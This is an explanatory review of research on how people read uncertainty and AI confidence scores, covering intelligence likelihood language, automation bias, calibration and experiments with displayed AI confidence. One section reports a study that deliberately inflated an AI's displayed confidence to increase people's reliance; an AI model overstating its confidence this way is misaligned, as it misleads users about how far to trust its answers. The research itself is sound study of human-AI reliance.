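US intelligence agencies have struggled to express both how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgment. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that Samuel Wilson, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That flawed estimate preceded the 2003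 invasion. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the agencies' rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. It divides likelihood into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), with "likely" at 55–80%. Confidence is separate and depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

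Suppose the manager's report gives a 70% chance that Poland will extend its subsidy, and the product gives that claim a trust score of 95. The 95 might mean that the evidence for the estimate is strong, or that the system copied the 70% correctly from an article. A hurried reader could easily take it as a 95% chance of an extension. An analyst who followed ICD 203 would write that an extension is likely, then state in a separate sentence how much confidence the evidence justifies and why. But the directive is a rule for writers, and doesn't show that readers distinguish likelihood from confidence.

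### Testing clearer wording

Putting a number beside every probability word is among the best supported of these remedies. In Budescu's survey, one group read the IPCC's sentences with its table of definitions. Another saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's readings were closer to the IPCC's definitions, varied less, differed less across languages, and distinguished more clearly between the terms. According to Fordham University, the ranges doubled the share of readings that agreed with the official definition for the most extreme words.

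A separate table of definitions is less useful because people often ignore such guidelines, as *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) observes. A product that explains "high confidence" only on a help page would probably have the same problem.

The order of the word and the number also affects how people interpret a probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that Jenkins and colleagues tested four phrasings: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word stood alone or came first, people tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one. When people saw only the number, they avoided the extreme answers, but most of their responses were still too low.

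Another approach is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu and colleagues based new definitions of the IPCC's words on Americans' everyday use of them, then checked the definitions against the answers of Australian and British participants. Only about 40% of those answers agreed with the new definitions, though that was more than the 26% that agreed with the IPCC's. Matching readers' usage also makes the definitions less informative, because people's own ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much wider than the IPCC's.

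Showing readers two easily confused numbers together had mixed results. In Westwood and colleagues' first experiment, showing people both the chance of winning and the vote share reduced the proportion who mistook the first for the second from 8.6% to 2.1%. But people who saw both numbers estimated the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only the chance of winning.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class. In their suggested rain forecast, a 30% chance means that in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. They would also explain that the 30% doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They expected this wording to reduce misunderstanding but didn't test it.

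Their wording also uses a natural frequency, a count of cases such as "3 out of 10" in place of a percentage. They support this with an anecdote about a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant trouble in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he said instead that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems, people seemed more at ease. Because the new wording both used a count and made clear that the count was of patients, the anecdote can't show whether "3 out of 10" is clearer than "30% of patients".

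*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes numbers as precise and unambiguous when they give the probability of a specific outcome. The rain survey is consistent with this, because its participants disagreed about which outcome the number referred to. Changing a trust score from "high" to 95% would do little to help readers who don't know what it is a percentage of.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

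A company might hesitate to print "between 80 and 95" for fear that a range looks less authoritative than a single number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the written statement. The drop with the range was too small to distinguish from chance.

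Across all four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence saying it could be "higher or lower" lowered trust by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure (0.03), and the sentence had a small one (0.21). The comparison slightly favors the range, because the sentence didn't say how far off the figure might be, and that gave readers good reason to trust the figure less.

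In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers rated an unemployment figure in a real news story. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure of 3.9% thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

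Earlier studies were less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research by Johnson and Slovic on how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. In one study, most people took the range as a sign of honesty. In a similar follow-up, participants were evenly split on honesty, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis found that ranges signalled honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants and the opposite to 8–20%. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people react in opposite ways.

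These studies concern official statistics, and the BBC's readers already trusted the statisticians, rating their trust at an average of 5.28 out of 7. People may trust an AI vendor less to begin with. Van der Bles and colleagues also note that people who had assumed a figure was exact are right to trust it somewhat less once they learn that it isn't.

Vaguer hints of uncertainty have little effect of any kind. People thought a figure with "estimated" or "around" added was no less certain than the bare number. They would probably react the same way to "estimated trust score: 95".

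Even when a number comes with a range, people may notice the range without registering how wide it is. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. Neither change had a clear effect on how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because people didn't know what would count as a wide range for unemployment. The manager might treat "95, give or take 2" and "95, give or take 20" as much the same, though a report with the second score could be one she ought to check.

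## Why do people rely too much, or too little, on an automated judgement?

A manager who knows exactly what a report's trust score of 95 means can still rely on the report too much or too little. Research on autopilots, alarms and other automated aids points to two main reasons. People often stop looking at the evidence once a machine monitors it for them. They also tend to know only how reliable the machine is in general, when they need to know how much to trust it in a particular case.

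### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described several ways that people use automation badly. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. It commonly begins with false alarms, which designers cause when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Most flags on a very accurate model's output are likewise false, because its errors are rare. "Abuse" is automating tasks without considering how the people left in charge will perform, a mistake made by designers and managers. A company that asked one employee to approve 500 AI-written reports a week would be an example.

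In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe cases of both misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may think that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

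They judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. These describe the person's trust, whereas the calibration and discrimination discussed earlier describe the score. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution if it changes as much as the system's capability does, and high specificity if it reflects the system's capability in a particular function or at a particular moment.

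The manager's trust isn't specific enough if she expects every report to have the archive's overall 70% chance of being flawless, when 95% of the reports on Germany and about 33% of those on smaller markets were flawless. If she then learns these figures but only adjusts her expectations to 75% for Germany and 65% for smaller markets, her trust has poor resolution.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A score of 95 by itself gives the manager only a hint about performance. If she finds a mistake in a report with that score, she can't tell whether it was a rare slip or a sign that the system handles Polish sources badly.

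### Errors that come with an automated aid

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments in simulated flight, Skitka describes a direct test of this tendency. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

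Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these errors of omission. Errors of commission happen when people follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

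*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that participants without an aid outperformed those with one. The figures in the NASA report show that this was true only when the aid failed. The table gives the average number of correct responses, and its middle row was calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
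| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about six. If students had kept behaving the same way, it would have stopped providing a net benefit once it failed on about 20% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fire could outweigh any number of correctly reset gauges.

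The students might have seen the gauges and discounted them, or they might never have looked at them. To find out, Skitka had 70 other students imagine a damaged aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. For each choice, they were told how reliable both sources were, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges.

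Given that information, the students usually followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also showed no overall preference for the computer, although people leaned towards whichever source called for action. Skitka concludes that the errors in the simulator came from a failure to check. But the students in the scenarios had nothing else to do, and couldn't overlook the second source because it was part of the question. Later experiments have found that such errors happen because some people skip the check, some see the contrary reading and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in.

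Reminders to check did little to reduce errors. In another experiment, 144 students used the simulator alone or in pairs. The number of errors didn't clearly change when a second person helped to monitor, when students learned in training that they must verify every instruction, or when the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. Teaching students about errors of commission and omission reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. Box's advice to validate critical data regardless of the score is much like the reminders that failed.

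### Why steady reliability reduces monitoring

People also monitor automation less closely when its reliability never seems to change. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute flight simulation sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the rest, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

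After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. In a later experiment with 12 people, those with constant reliability still monitored the automated task poorly when it was moved to the centre of the screen, so the display's position did not fully explain the problem.

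It is fair to call people "complacent", which suggests carelessness, only if they checked the machine less often than they should have. Someone with three tasks might sensibly spend less time on the one that a machine usually handles, and would still miss some of its failures. To show that people monitor too little, a researcher needs to work out how often someone with those tasks should check.

Personality doesn't offer a simple explanation either. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people generally were about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of failures, and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. If so, a company wouldn't catch more errors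 by having its most suspicious employees do the checking.

### Signals that change from case to case

People who know only a system's overall reliability have trouble deciding when to follow it. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested a remedy that closely resembles a trust score. Pilots in a simulator used a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make the situation worse.

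Some pilots knew only an automated aid's overall reliability. Others saw a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The pilots with this display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. Their trust also matched the aid's accuracy more closely.

The pilots could soon see from the aircraft whether a response was working, but the manager might not discover a wrong subsidy date until months after signing the lease. A changing signal also helps only if it drops when the aid is likely to be wrong. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, which is little more useful to its users than a fixed reliability figure.

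A likelihood alarm has several levels that indicate how probable the danger is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. ServiceNow's green, yellow and red percentages work similarly. Suppose an ordinary alarm sounds 100 times and 30 of the alarms are real. An operator who tires of the false ones may start to ignore them all. A likelihood alarm might mark 20 of the same alarms "urgent", of which 18 are real, and the other 80 "caution", of which 12 are real. The operator can then respond to the urgent ones at once and check the others when there is time.

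Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988. Their participants tracked a target while deciding whether a set of four numbers indicated a signal. Coloured or spoken alerts gave the likelihood of a signal. These graded alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their workload. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots watching for nearby aircraft did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

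### When an aid is worse than none

People can do worse with an unreliable automated aid than with no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose or detect problems, and estimated that this happened, on average, when the aid's reliability was below about 70%.

An aid can only do this kind of damage if people keep using it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75%, and notes that people depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. People can also rely too little on a very good aid. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had followed the aid every time.

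The 70% figure is an average over particular experiments, and a company shouldn't use it as a pass mark for trust scores, because the break-even point depends on how well people do unaided. In Skitka's simulator, students without an aid got about 84% of events right, and the break-even point estimated from her figures is nearer 80%. On a task where people barely do better than guessing, an aid that is right 65% of the time might still be useful.

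### Giving up "I don't know"

These experiments mostly involved gauges and alarms, but chatbots can also answer questions that people would otherwise leave unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants on whether access to AI changes people's willingness to admit ignorance.

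Marcoccia and colleagues asked every participant six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, but the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

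| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: payment explained at the start | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment rule shown at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

AI made people less accurate as well as less willing to decline. Without payment, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

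Payment for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, people with AI consulted it for 4.53 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.27 when they weren't, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. Payment had a similar effect on restoring "I don't know" answers with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect with AI. The gap between people with and without AI remained large.

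That gap cost people money. With these payments, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In experiment 3, paid participants without AI got 27% of questions right, got 32% wrong and declined the rest, and they lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

The experiments used only one kind of question, which Marcoccia and colleagues designed to make the AI fail. Nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right. The sums of money were also small, so a manager deciding whether to sign a lease might be more careful.

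### When it makes sense not to check

A person who accepts a wrong output hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. Checking takes time, and if a system is usually right, most checks find nothing. It is worth checking a claim if

w × d × L > c

where w is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on the error, and c is the cost of the check.

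Suppose the subsidy date in the manager's report has a 5% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong date would cost her company €20,000. A phone call to the ministry would take €40 of staff time and would certainly settle the matter. The call would prevent an average loss of €1,000, so she should make it. If a mistake would cost only €100, the call would prevent an average loss of €5, and she should skip it. Over 1,000 of these low-stakes claims, she would accept about 50 errors at a cost of €5,000 but save €40,000 in checking. An observer who counted only the errors might accuse her of over-reliance.

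People leave many chatbot answers unchallenged. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. The other 71.3% of replies weren't necessarily careless, because some answers may not have been worth checking and the transcripts don't record whether users looked elsewhere.

Researchers can distinguish sensible reliance on a system from bias towards it by seeing when people check its output. People who rely on it sensibly should check more when errors become more likely or more harmful, and when checking takes less effort. Those who are biased towards it will keep following it even when better evidence is easy to see and takes no effort to get.

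Several of the results are consistent with people relying on automation sensibly. Skitka's students did better overall with the aid, and those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors with it. People in the scenarios followed the more reliable source when they could see how reliable both were. In Parasuraman and colleagues' study, people monitored the automation well when they had no other task.

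Other results are harder to explain in this way. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also knew the gauges were always right, and could have checked them with a glance at another part of the same screen. Yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Even a glance took a little attention away from the tracking task, but explicit orders to verify should have changed the students' behaviour more than they did.

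People can also act sensibly on a false belief. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging how useful the automated and manual options are, and failing to notice that there are two options, as causes of misuse. A false belief may explain much of what Marcoccia and colleagues found. They argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In experiment 2, people with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5 in their answers. The payments favoured answering at anything above a 50% chance of being right, so anyone who really had a 73.5% chance should have answered. Their mistake was overconfidence, since only 17% of their answers were right.

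Misplaced confidence doesn't seem to have been the whole explanation. Paid participants got more questions right than unpaid participants who saw the same advice, so some unpaid participants must have had knowledge or doubts that they didn't bother to use. A stricter experiment would let people learn how accurate the AI is, then separately vary its accuracy, the effort of checking and the consequences of a mistake.

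Sensible reliance also requires a good estimate of w, which a trust score is supposed to provide. If a trust score of 95 leads the manager to underestimate w, she will skip checks worth making, even if she has no bias towards machines.

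## Do people decide better when they see a score?

Showing people an AI's confidence often changes which of its answers they accept. It improves their decisions less often, and usually by only a few percentage points. In their experiment with chatbot screenshots, Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of an answer. Other researchers have shown people a score, had them make decisions, usually for a small bonus, and counted how many they got right.

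### More selective but no more accurate

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test. In it, 72 paid online workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 guesses, earning five cents for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Each time, they guessed first, then saw information from an AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, given as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar people.

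Without a confidence score, participants switched to the AI's answer at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. When they saw the score, they switched much more often if it was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. But showing the score made no clear difference to the accuracy of their final decisions. Participants' own guesses were right 65% of the time, and the AI's were right 75% of the time.

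Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that people and the AI did poorly on the same cases. When the AI's confidence score was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so they had little reason to switch. When the score was low, their own guesses were no better than the AI's.

The best anyone can do with a score alone is to follow whichever is right more often at each level of the score, the AI or the person:

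best accuracy = Σ w_s × max(a_s, h_s)

Here w_s is the share of cases with score s, a_s is the AI's accuracy on them and h_s is the person's. Suppose an AI gives half its answers a high score, and 95% of those are right. It gives the other half a low score, and 55% of those are right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Someone who is right 65% of the time on both halves can reach 80% by following the AI on the first half and ignoring it on the second. But if the person is right 80% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, the AI is more accurate on both. The person's overall accuracy is still 65%, but they do best by following the AI every time, which gives 75% with or without a score.

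Zhang's participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling those participants that it was hidden. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without that information (83% in testing, compared with 84%).

### Overall accuracy and case-by-case scores

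A seller could instead tell users how accurate its system is overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that this did not improve people's decisions, while information about the AI's performance on similar past cases did. The paper draws lessons for physicians, but its evidence is a study of 272 people, apparently the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Those participants were US adults who signed up online to guess whether people in California earned more than $80,000.

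Behzad and colleagues compared five groups of participants. Each participant made 40 guesses for a bonus and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

| What people saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
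| The prediction, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did clearly better than the group without AI, by fewer than two right answers in 40. They also did slightly better than the AI, which would have scored 80% alone. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed from the others in ways that affected its score.

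An ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as the record on similar cases, despite the later paper's title. The results support giving people information about each case more than they support replacing confidence scores.

The overall figure of 80% probably did so little because it didn't help people choose which predictions to follow. The odds of following the AI were about a third higher among people who knew the figure than among those who saw only the predictions, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong predictions. Information about each case roughly doubled the odds of following right predictions.

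The confidence score helped people reject the AI's errors only when the score was low. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that four came with low confidence and four with misleadingly high confidence. Seeing the score cut the odds of accepting a low-confidence error by 39% but nearly tripled the odds of accepting a high-confidence one. The similar-case record cut the odds by 45% for low-confidence errors and nearly doubled them for high-confidence errors.

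In the 2025 figures, people who saw the similar-case record accepted more of the AI's confident errors than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted fewer than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. Gurney and colleagues nonetheless describe the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

The researchers produced the similar-case record by training a second, simpler model to predict where the first would go wrong. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%. The equivalent for the manager would be the archive's record on smaller markets instead of its overall 70%.

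People can also believe a score without acting on it. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested how people respond to a model's stated accuracy, its confidence in each prediction and the accuracy they observe for themselves. Displayed confidence clearly affected whether people believed a prediction was right, but it had no clear effect on how often they agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer or how much they said they trusted it. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, which reviews this work, observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted the model's answers.

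Zhang's participants acted on the confidence figure. They had practised on 20 cases and seen the answers, which may have given them a reason to take it seriously.

### Scores that are too high or too low

The AIs in those two income studies gave reasonably informative scores, but many products don't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI the same and varied only its displayed confidence.

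Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. There were three groups of 42 people. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third, varying by up to 15 points from photo to photo. Participants did ten photos to get used to the AI, answered questions about it, and then did 30 more photos.

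In the first experiment, participants never learned whether an answer was right. In the second, 126 new participants got help during the first ten photos. The researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, marked their final answer right or wrong after each photo, and reported the AI's accuracy at the end.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the mismatch | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
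|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no help | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70%, no help | | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80%, no help | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60%, with help | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70%, with help | | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80%, with help | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The misuse rate measures acceptance of wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures rejection of right advice. They can't both be shares of all the wrong or right advice people received. If the well-calibrated group had rejected 73% of right advice and accepted 28% of wrong advice, it would have accepted about 27% of advice overall, but it accepted 57%. The differences between groups are therefore easier to interpret than the rates.

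Without help, overconfidence raised the misuse rate from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised the disuse rate from 73% to 83%. Each reduced the benefit of having an AI by about 40% or more. People without an AI got about 65% of these photos right, so the group with the well-calibrated AI probably finished near 77%, and the two groups with miscalibrated AIs near 72%.

Only 26% of the overconfident AI's users recognised that its confidence was too high, and most people in both miscalibrated groups thought the AI's confidence was about right. They had little chance of noticing the error, since they could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses. Even if they had seen the correct answers to ten photos, they couldn't have judged its confidence reliably, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

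With help, 74% of the overconfident AI's users recognised the problem, probably largely because the researchers had told them about it. Their misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but their disuse rate, which measures how often they rejected good advice, rose from 73% to 80%. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so their gain in accuracy barely changed.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so someone who took the example literally would have corrected too far. But overcorrection can't explain the results for the underconfident AI. People who learned that its confidence scores were too low should have followed it more, yet they trusted its predictions less, and their decisions didn't clearly improve. Participants seem to have treated a badly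 calibrated score as a sign of a bad AI, although the AI's accuracy was 70% throughout.

A vendor that finds its scores are ten points too high would therefore do better to correct them than to publish a warning.

### Why an inflated score can help

In an earlier study, advice from an overconfident AI improved people's decisions. For *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had crowdworkers answer two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and their certainty on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants, which was fairly well calibrated.

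The researchers noticed that people changed their answer at all only about half the time. They used data on this behaviour to work out how to exaggerate the advice so that people would make better use of it. Their formula for the displayed confidence, when the advice favours an answer with log-odds A, is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

where α controls how fast displayed confidence rises and β sets the lowest level it can take. If α and β are both 1, for example, the display turns a real confidence of 60% into about 80%, and 90% into about 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

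They then recruited 50 Americans for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy improved more with exaggerated advice on nearly all of the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities.

The gap between the AI and the people it advised largely explains why exaggeration helped here and hurt in Li's experiment. Suppose a person is right with probability h and an AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the AI is

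a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

On the paintings, people were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%, which gives the advice about an 84% chance of being right when the two disagreed. Almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. In Li's experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%, which lowers that chance to about 56%, so people had much more to lose by following the AI indiscriminately. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies of AI confidence use an AI that is better than the people it assists. In such studies, any display that increases reliance tends to look helpful.

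Vodrahalli and colleagues stress that their method isn't suitable for practical use and can mislead people. Their participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was less reliable than it looked, but a manager who uses a product for a year can find this out. An inflated score would also be useless for deciding how many claims to check, because that requires the real probability of an error.

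### One score, scored steps or highlighted words

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others, so a product might score each part separately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of doing this with 192 US participants. All had experience with language models, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine.

Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with yes or no after reading an answer from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. They saw one of four displays:

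- the answer without any score
- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and its supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty
- the answer with its less certain words shaded in darker red

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
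| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Scored steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly changed how many questions people got right or how long they took. The single score made people less sure of their own answers. One participant who saw it said that at around 50%, "I had to really dig" to check the response. But on average, the score didn't clearly change how often people checked the AI or agreed with it.

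Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Most words in an answer are easy for a model to predict, so few were highlighted in red, and perhaps people found that reassuring.

The most worrying effect was that people who saw scored steps checked other sources less. By the study's main estimate, they clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores. They also searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. That would be sensible if the scores were accurate, but the researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated to reflect current practice.

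A manager with a separate score for each claim might therefore be less likely to open the ministry's web page. But the experiment can't show that the level of detail was the cause, because the displays differed in other ways. For example, the highlighted words used token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated uncertainty. A diagram also takes more effort to read than a bar.

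### Information that people don't use

People don't always benefit from a score, even when it contains useful information. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten. People without AI got 25% right. With AI advice, the average rose to between 54% and 61%, depending on what else the display showed. The group that saw the AI's probability for every possible answer did best, at 60.5%, but not clearly better than people who saw only its prediction.

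Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to that group's answers. The rule used the AI's top answer if it was far enough ahead of the second choice, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers worked this out after the experiment, so a rule fixed in advance might do less well. Even so, the probabilities seem to have contained information that participants saw but failed to use. Participants also rated this display as clearer than written explanations or heatmaps, so asking users whether they understand a score is a poor test of whether it helps them.

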